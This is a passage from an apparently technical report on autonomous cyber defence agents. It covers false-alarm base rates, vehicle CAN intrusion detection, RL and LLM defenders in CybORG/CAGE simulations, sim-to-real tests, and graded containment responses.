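A lack of sensor reports is also evidence, but often weak evidence. Suppose the sensors then report nothing for a minute, which would happen with 90% of compromised systems and 99% of healthy ones. The same calculation lowers the probability of compromise only from 29% to 27%, so an agent that treated a quiet minute as proof that the system was healthy would be making a serious mistake.

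The agent must also allow for changes that its sensors miss, such as the malware entering the communications system later in the scenario. If the agent is 80% sure that the attempt it detected was an attack, and expects half of such attacks to succeed, it should put the probability of compromise at 40% without waiting for more evidence. In Release 2.0, the agent becomes most confident about the vehicle management system, where the malware started, only when the vehicle begins to respond abnormally.

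A small computer can do these calculations easily, but finding trustworthy numbers to put into them is harder. Developers would have to know how often each sign appears on healthy and compromised systems, and which signs tend to occur together. If one damaged file causes both a failed check and a crash, an agent that counts them as independent evidence will overestimate the probability of a compromise.

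### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. The detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Events | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | about 10 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

Only about 1% of the alarms are real. A detector that caught every malicious event would barely change this share. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 would leave about 10 false alarms a day, so about half of all alarms would be real.

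In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson warned against judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring the base rate, which is how common attacks are. He imagined a small office network that produced 1,000,000 log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. He doubted that the problem would ease, because faster computers would produce more records while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

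The NATO group assumes a capable enemy who has probably already got in. If so, attacks are not rare, and the machine is more likely to be compromised. Even on a compromised machine, though, most events are harmless, and the agent has to work out which program to remove.

Axelsson feared that a security officer who received too many false alarms would start to ignore them all. An agent that acts on its alarms would not start ignoring them, and could disconnect or delete something a thousand times a day. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. An agent's own actions can also make its detectors less reliable, because a computer that it has just restarted or cut off will behave unusually. The agent therefore needs a threshold for acting that takes account of the harm a mistake would cause.

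The agent can greatly reduce false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree. If each has the error rates above and their mistakes are independent, false alarms fall from 1,000 a day to about one, while nearly all the true alarms remain. But two detectors that read the same CAN messages will often make the same mistakes. A network detector and a check on engine temperature are more likely to fail for different reasons.

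### What recent tests have measured

Liu and colleagues tested detectors of less than 1 MB each, small enough for a vehicle. They used two collections of CAN traffic from real cars, ROAD and Car-Hacking, and divided each training set unevenly among five imaginary vehicles, so some had very few examples of certain attacks or of normal driving. A teacher model, an LLM in the cloud, then labelled altered copies of selected windows of traffic to help train the small detectors. The results below are for the largest of the three teachers, which has 7 billion parameters.

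| Test data and vehicle | Normal windows flagged as attacks, before and after teaching | Windows of one attack type identified correctly, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ROAD, vehicle 0 | 1.1%, then 0.27% | Reversing light switched on: 85%, then 99.7% |
| ROAD, vehicle 3 | 0.2%, then 0.5% | False coolant temperature: 0.6%, then 90% |
| ROAD, vehicle 4 | 73%, then 6.6% | Reversing light switched on: 99.98%, then 99.5% |
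| Car-Hacking, vehicle 0 | 0.01%, then 0.04% | Flooding: 13%, then 98.7% |

The teaching fixed some severe weaknesses, though two of the detectors flagged slightly more of the normal traffic afterwards. The table also shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide. Before teaching, the Car-Hacking detector labelled 91% of all windows correctly but identified only 13% of the flooding windows.

Even the lower false-alarm rates would cause problems on the road. If a bus carries 1,000 messages a second and the detector checks each block of 64 once, it examines about 56,000 blocks an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.27% would then produce about 150 false alarms an hour. The fan controller in the Army experiment goes offline for 20 seconds during a software replacement, so an agent that replaced the software after every false alarm would keep the controller offline for 50 minutes in every hour. The best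 rate in the table, 0.01%, would still produce about six false alarms an hour, too many to justify drastic action on a single alarm.

Standard test data hides this problem because it contains so many attacks. In the Car-Hacking files, between 13% and 16% of the messages are malicious. At 14%, more than 99% of the alarms from the detector in the base-rate example would be real. If only 10 events in a million were malicious, about 1% of its alarms would be real.

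Test results also transfer poorly from one vehicle to another. Koltai and colleagues ran five detection methods on seven public collections of CAN data, without extensive tuning for each. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of normal traffic recognised as normal. Guessing scores 50%. The method that learns the order of identifiers scored 99.8% on data from a Volvo but only 55.6% on ROAD. A method that draws a boundary around normal traffic statistics scored 56.6% on the Volvo data and 96.5% on ROAD. Each method did well on the data its inventors had originally used.

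Some of the data may make detection too easy. The Car-Hacking researchers recorded normal traffic while the car was moving but carried out their attacks while it was stationary, so a detector could score well partly by recognising that the car was stationary. Koltai and colleagues left out a widely cited method after finding that two figures in its published results had apparently been swapped, which inflated its reported performance. The researchers who published the method confirmed the error.

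The survey *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025) re-ran published detectors and found that some detected certain attacks poorly. *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) concludes that detectors trained without labelled attacks usually have problems with false alarms, and that a single detector for all types of vehicle is still a long way off.

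Computing power is a smaller obstacle. In *FedLiTeCAN*, S, Narang and Alladi (2025) ran a 0.4 MB detector on a Jetson Nano, a cheap single-board computer, in 0.608 milliseconds per message. It labelled 98.5% of messages correctly on two CAN datasets, but that figure does not separate false alarms from missed attacks. The detector could check about 1,600 messages a second one at a time. A flooded bus can carry more, so it might fall behind during an attack unless it processed messages in batches. Liu and colleagues tested their vehicle detectors on a laptop with a graphics processor, so it is unclear how fast they would run on a vehicle's own hardware.

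LLMs could help an agent interpret logs, which are partly in words and vary in format. They can read log entries directly, summarise them, or search a larger store for the relevant ones. Reading every entry would be demanding, since a million events a day is about 12 every second, and a summary may leave out the one entry that matters. It is more practical to have a small detector choose what the LLM examines. Liu and colleagues did this with CAN traffic, sending the LLM mainly the windows on which the detector was less than 90% confident. On these windows, the LLM's accuracy was about 39 to 42 percentage points higher than the detector's. The vehicle used the LLM's answer only if it arrived in time, and otherwise kept the detector's.

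False-alarm rates for log-reading agents are hard to compare with these figures. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 papers and found that researchers often assess such agents in ways that do not allow comparison. They also note that success at the final task does not show whether an agent used the evidence faithfully. This matters because a built-in agent might remove a malicious program for a reason it invented, then apply the same reasoning to a healthy one.

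### When normal behaviour changes

A detector that works well when installed may get worse even if its code does not change. Software updates add new connections and processes, and a new mission may take a vehicle into a hotter climate or require its radios to stay silent. This change in normal behaviour is called drift. An anomaly detector will flag the new behaviour as suspicious and may also miss attacks that resemble the old behaviour.

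*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a real software update. The researchers monitored the processor and memory use of seven cloud programs that directed small self-driving vehicles in a parking system. One simple detector caught 60% of the anomalies, but only 6% of its alarms were correct. The anomalies were faults that the researchers injected, so the results do not show how well the system would find intruders.

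The researchers used reinforcement learning to choose a suitable detector for each program. They scored the result with F1, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are real, with a maximum of 1. The score fell from 0.69 before the update to 0.52 after it. A separate monitor took about ten minutes to report drift because three statistical tests had to agree first. Retraining raised the score to 0.65 on the new behaviour. The score on the old behaviour stayed at 0.69 because the training included both old and new examples.

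That recovery depended on help that a built-in agent may not have. The method relied on a human operator to label the anomalies and start the retraining, and the researchers stood in for the operator with perfect labels. An isolated vehicle would have to wait for contact or retrain without human help. Ten minutes is also a long time for an agent to act on alarms from a detector that has become unreliable.

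Drift affects host events as well. *METANOIA* (2025) studies detectors that trace how programs and files on a computer affect one another, and reports that drift can give them an unacceptable rate of false alarms. Simply adding continuous learning to correct for drift weakens these detectors' ability to find intrusions. If malware is already active while a detector learns, the detector may learn to treat the malware's behaviour as normal.

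Engineers could tell the agent about each planned update so that it is temporarily less sensitive to changes. That would prevent many false alarms, but in the NATO group's vehicle scenario the malware arrived during maintenance, so an agent that accepted every change made in the workshop would have accepted the malware too. The agent would need to verify which files the engineers meant to install, and keep monitoring what those files did once the vehicle was back in use.

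## Choosing a response

Once an agent detects signs of a compromise, it has to choose a response, usually before the evidence is conclusive. It needs a rule for weighing the probability of an attack against the harm a mistake would cause.

### When an alarm justifies an action

Let *C* be the cost of acting when there is no attack. Let *L* be the loss that the action averts when there is one, after subtracting the cost of the action itself. If the probability of an attack is *p*, acting gains *pL* and wastes (1 − *p*)*C* on average. The agent should act when the gain is larger, which is when

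*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose restarting a healthy server does 10 units of harm, and restarting it during an attack prevents a net 490 units. Restarting is then worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is above 10/500, or 2%. An alarm that is real 1% of the time, like those in the base-rate example, does not justify a restart, which would prevent 4.9 units of harm on average and cause 9.9. At 3%, a restart would be justified, even though the alarm would still be false 97% of the time.

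Each action has its own threshold. After the failed integrity check in the earlier example, the agent put the probability of compromise at 29%, which is more than enough to justify a restart. But suppose the only remedy is to shut down the vehicle's battle management system, which causes a loss of 400 if the alarm is false and averts the same loss of 490 if it is real. The threshold is then 45%, so the agent should leave the system running.

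The formula is hard to use because designers have to put lost working hours, a failed mission and an injured crew on one scale, and an error in that scale shifts every threshold. The formula also treats the decision as final. A real agent can wait for more evidence, but the attacker can use that time to spread.

### A sequence of decisions

Researchers usually describe the longer problem as a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observed" means the agent cannot see the state directly. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) write the process as (*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, Ω, *O*, γ) in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*. An invented network of one laptop and one server illustrates each part.

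| Part | Meaning | In the small network |
|---|---|---|
| States, *S* | Every condition the network can be in | Neither machine compromised, only the laptop, only the server, or both |
| Actions, *A* | What the agent can do | Wait, or restore the laptop from a clean copy |
| Transition probabilities, *P* | How likely each next state is, given the present state and action | If the laptop is compromised and the agent waits, the attacker has a 20% chance each minute of taking the server |
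| Observations, Ω, and their probabilities, *O* | What the agent can see, and how likely it is in each state | An alarm, which sounds in 80% of minutes when the laptop is compromised and 2% when it is clean |
| Reward, *R* | The points for each step | −1 a minute for a compromised laptop, −10 a minute for a compromised server, −4 for a restoration |
| Discount, γ | How much later rewards count | 1, so that all minutes count equally |

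The agent's aim is to choose actions that make the expected total reward, Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ, as high as possible.

An agent that looks several minutes ahead may choose differently from one that looks only one minute ahead. Suppose the agent is certain that the laptop is compromised and the server is not. Waiting one minute loses 1 point for the laptop and, on average, 0.2 × 10 = 2 points for the server. That is less than the 4 points lost by a restoration, so an agent that looked only one minute ahead would wait, and would do the same a minute later. Over five minutes, the chance that the attacker has the server rises from 20% to 36%, 49%, 59% and 67%. Waiting all five minutes loses 5 points for the laptop and about 23 for the server, or 28 in all. If a restoration works at once, the agent should restore the laptop whenever the probability of compromise exceeds 4/28, or about 14%. This is the same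 threshold formula, with *C* = 4 and *L* = 24.

Nobody can solve a realistic version of this problem exactly. If each of 37 computers is either clean or compromised, the network has about 137 billion possible states, and the agent would need a probability for each. Practical methods use approximations. For example, Doppalapudi and colleagues give their agents the current alerts and a fading record of past ones instead of a full set of probabilities.

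The transition probabilities also rest on an assumption about the attacker. The 20% in the example is based on one intruder's habits and would be different for a more patient or reckless intruder. An agent that has learned the best response to one attacker may therefore respond badly to another.

### Four kinds of decision-maker

Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026), in *COHORT*, sort defensive agents into scripted agents, planners, RL agents and LLM agents.

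**Condition-action rules** link a sign of attack to a fixed response, such as "if this signature appears, isolate the computer". They are fast, need little computing power and are easy to inspect. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) note in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that organisations already use such rules to isolate or reinstall computers without a person in the loop, but say they know of no defender in production whose responses were learned through reinforcement learning (RL).

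A simple rule ignores how likely the alarm is to be false. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that shut down or isolated any computer showing a sign of attack. The rule held the attacker back well, but adding simulated office workers, whose ordinary activity set off more false alerts, doubled the combined cost of attack and defence against one attacker from 4,721 to 9,525. Designers can add exceptions and thresholds, but they have to foresee the situations that need them.

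**Planners** search for a response by predicting what each action would lead to, as in the tree described earlier. To predict an attack, they need a model of the attacker. A common one is an attack graph, which records the steps an intruder could take and which steps make others possible. For instance, eavesdropping on a network lets the intruder try to read the data sent over it. The planner looks for an action that causes little disruption and cuts the paths to the most important assets. It can handle combinations of steps that no rule covers, and it can justify its choice by showing the path the action was chosen to cut.

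A planner's choices depend on the accuracy of its graph. Nyberg and colleagues built a graph to train their agents but had no practical way to tell from the network's data which programs were vulnerable, so they assumed a vulnerability on every computer. A planner that relied on such a graph would find attack paths everywhere and might shut down far too much. If the graph left out a real weakness, the planner would shut down too little.

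**RL agents** learn a policy, usually a small neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action. At first the choices are close to random. After each batch of simulated attacks, the training program raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the rest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which most of these researchers use, limits how far one batch can change the policy.

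Training an RL agent on a real network takes far too long. Nyberg and colleagues trained their agents on 2 million simulated steps. On their test network, where each step took 30 seconds, the same training would have lasted almost two years, and the agent would have been shutting down healthy machines for much of that time. RL agents therefore learn in simulators, where a poor simulation or a badly specified reward can lead them to learn the wrong behaviour. They make decisions quickly, but those decisions are hard to explain. Nyberg and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate one agent's policy, but the tree did not fully represent what the policy had learned.

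Many RL policies have a fixed number of inputs, so adding a computer to the network means retraining them. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* avoids this with a graph neural network, which condenses a network of any size into a fixed-length summary. Nyberg and colleagues also use a graph that shows the agent each computer's type and connections but not its name.

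**LLM agents** choose an action based on a written description of the situation. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), the description lists the agent's last action and its result, messages from other defenders, and any suspicious activity. The LLM replies with an action and a reason. If the software cannot interpret the reply, the agent does nothing for that step.

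An LLM can adapt to a new instruction immediately, but it can also misinterpret a simple one. Before the researchers defined the action "Remove", the LLM interpreted it as disconnecting a computer instead of deleting malicious processes. It also sometimes attributed one defender's message to another. If the LLM writes down its reasons, a person can find such errors more easily afterwards, but when the agent is isolated, nobody can read those reasons in time.

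Most of these agents pick from a short list of actions, but the LLM agents in COHORT write commands for firewalls, switches and routers. One agent proposes a fix, another writes the commands and a third criticises them. The system then repeats the original attack on an emulated network running the manufacturers' own software, and checks that legitimate traffic still gets through. Across 1,782 attempts, 46.7% of the fixes hindered the attack and preserved connectivity, compared with 10.7% for a single agent with the same model and tools.

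Dividing the work helped, but more than half the fixes still failed. The connectivity check sent only one test message on the local network and one web request, so some of the successful fixes might have broken something else. The attacker in these tests also repeated the same steps each time and never tried to get round the fix. Testing each fix on a copy of the network is a sensible precaution for an office, but a small vehicle is unlikely to carry a copy of its own systems.

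### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Many published comparisons of defenders use CybORG (the Cyber Operations Research Gym), a simulator in which "blue" agents defend a network against "red" ones. It is the basis of the CAGE challenges, public competitions that a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States has run since 2021. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two challenges involved a small company network and the third a network of drones.

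The company network had 13 computers. One scripted attacker, B-line, headed straight for the operational server, while another, Meander, explored one part of the network after another. Defenders started at zero and could only lose points, including 10 for every step in which the attacker held that server. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a winning entry that lost an average of 8.09 points to B-line and 4.58 to Meander over 100 steps, which means each attacker held the server for less than one step on average.

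The entrants knew which attackers to expect. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the winner of the first challenge trained one policy against B-line, another against Meander and a third to choose between them. This shows that RL can learn an excellent response to an opponent it has trained against, but if an intruder resembled neither attacker, the third policy would have to choose between two poorly suited policies.

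CAGE 4, which ran in 2024, is much harder. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues say they designed it to test whether a team of RL agents could protect a network too large for one agent. According to TTCP's official description, *CAGE Challenge 4*, five defenders protect a headquarters and two deployed military networks, which are divided into security zones. Each zone has 3 to 10 user computers and 1 to 6 servers, numbers that change each episode. The defenders can see only their own zones, and some can exchange messages of just eight bits.

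The attacker starts in a contractor's undefended network, so the defenders can never expel it completely. It can gain further footholds when simulated users open phishing emails or connect to a compromised service. About 1% of those users' actions also trigger a false alert. The defenders can respond in the following ways.

| Action | Steps | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse | 2 | Looks for malicious files on one computer |
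| Deploy decoy | 2 | Sets up a fake service that raises an alert if the attacker touches it |
| Remove | 3 | Tries to stop the processes that monitoring has identified as malicious |
| Restore | 5 | Returns a computer to a known good state, but stops its users working meanwhile |
| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Closes or opens the connection between two zones |

Timing matters because an attacker who has found a weak service needs only eight steps to break in, gain full control and stop the service, while the defender needs seven to analyse a computer and then restore it.

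The defenders lose points when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts a service. Most penalties are between 1 and 5 points, but the penalty for a failure in the zone running the current mission is 10. The final score is the average over 100 episodes of 500 steps each.

Rice and colleagues re-ran the two CAGE 4 defenders whose creators had released the code and trained policies. One, KEEP, represents the network as a graph, and the other, H-MARL Expert, uses a top-level policy to choose among specialised ones. They also wrote a new attacker, which gains full control sooner and then spends more of its time disrupting services.

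| Defender | Published score | Score when re-run | Score against the new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −1,115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −842.76 |

The published scores are therefore genuine, but small differences between defenders' scores mean little. Two runs of the same KEEP policy on the same 100 networks can differ by up to 14.9 points, because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. The first and second entries on the official leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart.

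Rice and colleagues also found that the simulator deducts one point for every Restore action, a penalty missing from the official tables. This penalty accounts for about 40 of the 51 points separating the two defenders. So H-MARL Expert's lead comes mostly from using Restore less often, and much less from keeping users at work or limiting the attacker's disruption.

Castro and colleagues used CAGE 4 to compare LLM agents with RL agents. Averaged over several attackers, a team of five RL agents based on KEEP scored −493, and a team using the LLM GPT-4o-mini scored −2,547.2. Against one attacker that focused on disrupting services, the LLM team did worse than no defence at all. A run took 45 seconds with the RL team, excluding training time, and 78 minutes with the LLM team.

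The comparison put the LLMs at a disadvantage. The RL agents had trained on the penalties that decided the result, but the researchers did not tell the LLMs how the simulator calculated the score, because they wanted realistic reasoning. They also warned the LLMs that restoring a computer would disrupt its users, and the LLM they examined most closely avoided Restore and set up decoys instead. Each test covered only two episodes, and GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than the LLMs that broke into Zero Energy. The result is good evidence that a small LLM with general instructions loses to an agent trained for the task, but poor evidence about what a current LLM could do.

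### Combining the two

RL agents are smaller and faster than LLMs, but they are limited to what they learned in training and lack LLMs' broad knowledge. In 2026, three groups of researchers tried to combine the advantages of both.

Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, use the LLM only as a teacher. During training, their program collects situations in which a compromise has just spread to another computer. Every so often, it shows up to 20 of them to an LLM, which recommends an action for each affected computer. If the RL agent later picks a recommended action in such a situation, it earns a small bonus:

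*r̃* = *r* + β*w*

Here *r* is the simulator's ordinary reward, *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly the advice favours the action, and β is 0.01. Bad advice can therefore add at most 0.01 to any one reward, and the LLM never chooses an action itself.

The researchers discard the LLM after training, partly because it would respond too slowly and partly because they do not want a live defence to rely on its output. The table gives average scores after 300,000 training steps. Its middle column shows the best of several schemes that award bonuses by a fixed formula, based on the threats the defender can see.

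| Challenge and attacker | Plain PPO | PPO with formula bonuses | Ask the Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

The advice helped in every case, though only the second improvement is large. It helped more early in training. Against B-line in CAGE 2, for instance, the advised agent scored −61.3 after 100,000 steps, compared with −89.7 for plain PPO. None of the final scores comes close to the earlier winning entry's −8.09 and −4.58, so the method makes ordinary training more efficient but does not produce the best known defender. The researchers also adapted the LLM's instructions to each attacker, which they could not do for an attacker nobody had seen.

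In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2026), the small agent copies the LLM outright. The teacher is an LLM with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), already trained on cyber security text. The student has 64,910. For each situation *s*, training reduces the loss

−log π(*a*ₜₑₐ꜀ₕₑᵣ | *s*)

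where π is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's choice. A student that gives it a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3.0, which falls to 0.7 when the probability reaches 50%.

After 240 episodes in a modified version of CAGE 2, the student defended the network about as well as its teacher and better than plain PPO. The researchers then trained PPO for 50,000 episodes. Its average sometimes rose above the student's but never stayed above it. They repeated the experiment on networks of 4 to 12 computers, training a separate student for each. The method worked reasonably well on most of them, but on the 7-computer network PPO overtook the student after about 700 episodes.

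The LLM beat RL in Tholl and colleagues' tests, the reverse of what Castro and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Tholl and colleagues kept revising the LLM's instructions until its score in the simulator improved, which is a kind of manual training on the simulator.

The student's parameters would take up about a quarter of a megabyte, which is small enough for almost any vehicle. But the student copies the teacher's mistakes. When the researchers let agents keep learning from the simulator's rewards, the agents' performance fell back towards that of plain PPO, and none of seven attempted remedies let them consistently surpass the teacher. An agent of this kind might therefore get worse if it kept learning during a mission.

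Doppalapudi and colleagues keep the LLM in charge. In their design, a planner chooses which part of the network to defend for the next five steps, and an executor chooses whether to set up a decoy there, isolate a computer or do nothing. An RL policy or an LLM with no training for the task can fill either role. They tested the combinations against a scripted attacker in Cyberwheel, another simulator. The table shows the share of steps in which the attacker took over another computer and, after the slash, the share in which it disrupted its final target. The LLM is Llama-3.3-70B.

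| Computers in the network | RL in both roles | LLM planner, RL executor | LLM in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.32% / 1.22% | 7.15% / 16.45% | 1.15% / 0.10% |
| 100 | 14.88% / 5.10% | 11.95% / 3.20% | 1.40% / 0.05% |
| 1,010 | 17.95% / 15.20% | 11.75% / 9.25% | 1.00% / 0.00% |

The same LLM worked at all three network sizes, while the researchers had to retrain the RL agents for each. Most of the benefit came from the executor, so choosing where to act was less of a problem than choosing what to do there. Larger models did not always do better. A 70-billion-parameter model specialised in cyber security did nearly as well as Llama on the smallest network, but on the largest it let the attacker take another computer in 14.45% of steps, compared with 1.85% for a specialised model with 8 billion parameters.

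These figures measure only the attacker's progress. The simulator penalises isolating a healthy computer, but the published results omit the total reward and the number of healthy computers each defender cut off. A defender that isolated nearly everything could score well in the table while making the network useless. The researchers also ran each test with a single random seed and 20 episodes, so they do not know how much the results would vary. Llama-3.3-70B ran on a data-centre processor, and its compressed parameters alone occupy roughly 40 GB. A ship or a fixed site could accommodate that, but a small drone would need a model closer in size to the distilled student.

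### From the simulator to a real network

Almost all these scores come from simulators, and the decisive test is whether a policy still works outside the simulator it was trained in. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The first is the difference between the simulated network, including its users and attackers, and the real one. The second is how designers model the task, because they may leave out observations or actions that matter. An agent can learn quirks of the simulator, score very well there and behave unpredictably elsewhere.

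Even moving a policy from one simulator to another can make it much less effective. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026), an attacking policy won 99.1% of episodes in its original simulator but 47.4% in another, after the researchers had translated its observations and actions.

Nyberg and colleagues provide the best measurement for defenders. They trained two RL agents in a simulator, then put them in charge of 37 virtual machines running real Windows and Linux software. An automated program attacked the network for two hours at a time while simulated employees sent emails and opened files. Every 30 seconds, the defending agent could shut down a computer, cut it off from other parts of the network or wait. One agent had trained with perfect information and the other with noise, meaning that the simulator gave it false alerts, and hid real ones, 1% of the time.

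The researchers added the cost of compromised computers to the cost of those the defender had taken out of use. The table gives average costs with the simulated employees present, so lower is better. The "exploratory" attacker roamed widely, while the "guided" one went directly to the payroll computer.

| Defender | Exploratory: damage by attacker | Exploratory: disruption by defender | Exploratory: total | Guided: total |
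|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| RL, trained without noise | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| RL, trained with noise | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| Human | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Some skill transferred from the simulator to the network, although the simulator was much simpler. The agent trained with noise beat both the rule and inaction against the exploratory attacker. Against the guided attacker, however, every automated defender did worse than inaction. That attacker compromised few valuable machines, so defenders could prevent little loss, and the agents incurred heavy penalties for acting on false alerts.

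The action threshold explains this. An agent trained only on true alerts learns, in effect, that every alert is real, and when an attack is certain, almost any action is justified. Training with noise made the second agent more cautious, but not cautious enough. With employees present, the real network produced false alerts for each type of attack step 3.3% of the time, about three times the rate in training.

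The result also depends on how the researchers valued each loss. If the agent trained with noise behaved the same way, the guided attacker's damage would have to be valued about 25% higher for the agent to be worth having on a network without employees, and about 3.4 times as high on a network with them.

The human defenders did best against the exploratory attacker and about as well as doing nothing against the guided one. There were only five, all experienced in analysing logs, so the exact averages mean little. But they stopped about as much damage as the most aggressive agents with much less disruption, which suggests that the alerts contained enough information to make much better decisions than any of the agents did.

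Some differences between the simulator and the network were unplanned. On the network, the attacker's first computer had no monitoring software by mistake, so the agents could not see or isolate it, whereas in the simulator they could shut the attacker out completely. In an early version, isolating a computer also blocked its alerts, so the agent could not see what happened there next. Commands sometimes failed, but the agent proceeded as if they had worked. The simulated employees switched computers back on after the agent had shut them down, until the researchers removed that ability.

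Removing up to three machines from the network at random had no significant effect on any agent. None of those machines was on the guided attacker's route, so this was a mild test, but it suggests that graph-based policies can cope with small changes in layout. The attacker's strategy affected the results more than any other factor tested.

The CAGE 4 results support that. Against the new attacker that Rice and colleagues wrote, KEEP and H-MARL Expert each lost about six times as many points as before. Part of the increase was unavoidable, since the new attacker does more damage with every computer it controls. To find out how much was avoidable, the researchers added a rule that was given the exact list of computers the attacker held and ordered restorations when a defender was free. The rule recovered 67% of KEEP's extra loss and 59% of H-MARL Expert's. No real agent has such perfect information,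 but the defenders clearly could have done much more.

Nyberg and colleagues suggest training an agent in a simulator and then refining it with data from the real network. This might suit military vehicles, because data from one would apply to the nearly identical vehicles in its fleet. But engineers could not record the methods of an enemy that had not yet attacked.

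## Containing an intrusion and restoring service

Containment limits what an intruder can do next, and restoration returns the system to useful work. Both interrupt legitimate work, sometimes more than the attack would have. The agents that defended the 37-machine network could only shut a computer down, disconnect it or wait, so acting on a false alert took a whole machine out of use. A built-in agent can have milder options.

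### Containment, from mild to drastic

| Action | What it stops | What legitimate work it interrupts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow a process | Attacks that need many operations or quick replies | The program becomes sluggish, and its connections may time out | Cancel the delay |
| Suspend a process | Everything the process does | All the program's work, and any program waiting for it | Resume the process |
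| Kill a process | The running copy of the malware | The same, and any unsaved data | Restart the program; the unsaved data stays lost |
| Revoke credentials | New logins with a stolen password or key | Every person and service using that account | Issue new credentials |
| Block a connection | The attacker's orders, data theft and spread by that route | All legitimate traffic on the same route | Remove the block |
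| Filter messages | Messages that match a forged or dangerous pattern | Genuine messages that match it too | Remove or narrow the filter |
| Isolate a machine | Spread to other machines and control from outside | Every service that other machines get from it | Reconnect the machine once it is clean |

This order is only a rough guide to the harm a mistake would cause. Slowing a brake controller by half a second is more dangerous than disconnecting the car's music player, so designers have to rate each action separately for each component.

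Some of these actions achieve less than they seem to. Killing a process destroys the evidence in its memory, though suspending it first preserves that evidence. A scheduled task or a second malicious process may also start the malware again. If the agent revokes a stolen password, an intruder who has already logged in may be able to carry on unless the agent also ends any open sessions. Malware can keep encrypting the files on a computer after the agent isolates it.

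Filtering is more selective than blocking, but on a CAN bus the agent can filter only at a gateway between two buses or in hardware attached to a controller. A filter that checked only the identifier would stop a masquerade attack, but it would also block the real controller once that controller recovered.

Adding more blocks and filters brings diminishing returns. Frydman and colleagues kept each successful fix in place while adding the next. By the fourth fix, the attacker completed 52% fewer steps, and further fixes didn't improve on that.

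### Slowing a suspicious program

An agent can also start with a very mild action and strengthen it as evidence grows. Somayaji and Forrest (2000) took this approach in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* with pH (short for process homeostasis), a Linux kernel modification that monitored the system calls of every running program. They did not expect ever to eliminate false alarms, so they wanted a response mild enough that an occasional false alarm would not matter.

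For each program, pH learned which system calls normally came shortly before which others. It later treated a call as anomalous if the calls just before it formed a combination that it had not recorded. If *n* of a process's last 128 calls were anomalous, and *n* was above zero, pH delayed each new call by

delay = *k* × 2ⁿ

where *k* was 0.04 seconds in the experiments. One anomaly therefore delayed each call by 0.08 seconds, and four delayed it by 0.64 seconds. By the same formula, ten would cause a delay of 41 seconds and 20 a delay of nearly 12 hours. A single odd call was barely noticeable, and its effect disappeared after another 128 calls. A program that kept behaving oddly came to a practical halt.

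pH could also refuse to let a suspicious process start another program. The researchers tested both responses on three attacks that gave an intruder full control of the computer.

| Attack | Delays alone | Refusing to start another program |
|---|---|---|
| A secret password built into the remote login program | The intruder got in, but the connection was very slow | Stopped the attack |
| A buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in the same program | The intruder got in, with a delay of 0.64 seconds per call | Stopped the attack |
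| A kernel flaw exploited through the mail program | Stopped the attack in practice, with delays of at least two hours | No effect |

Neither response was enough for all three attacks, but together they were. The monitoring was cheap, making a long software build about 4% slower.

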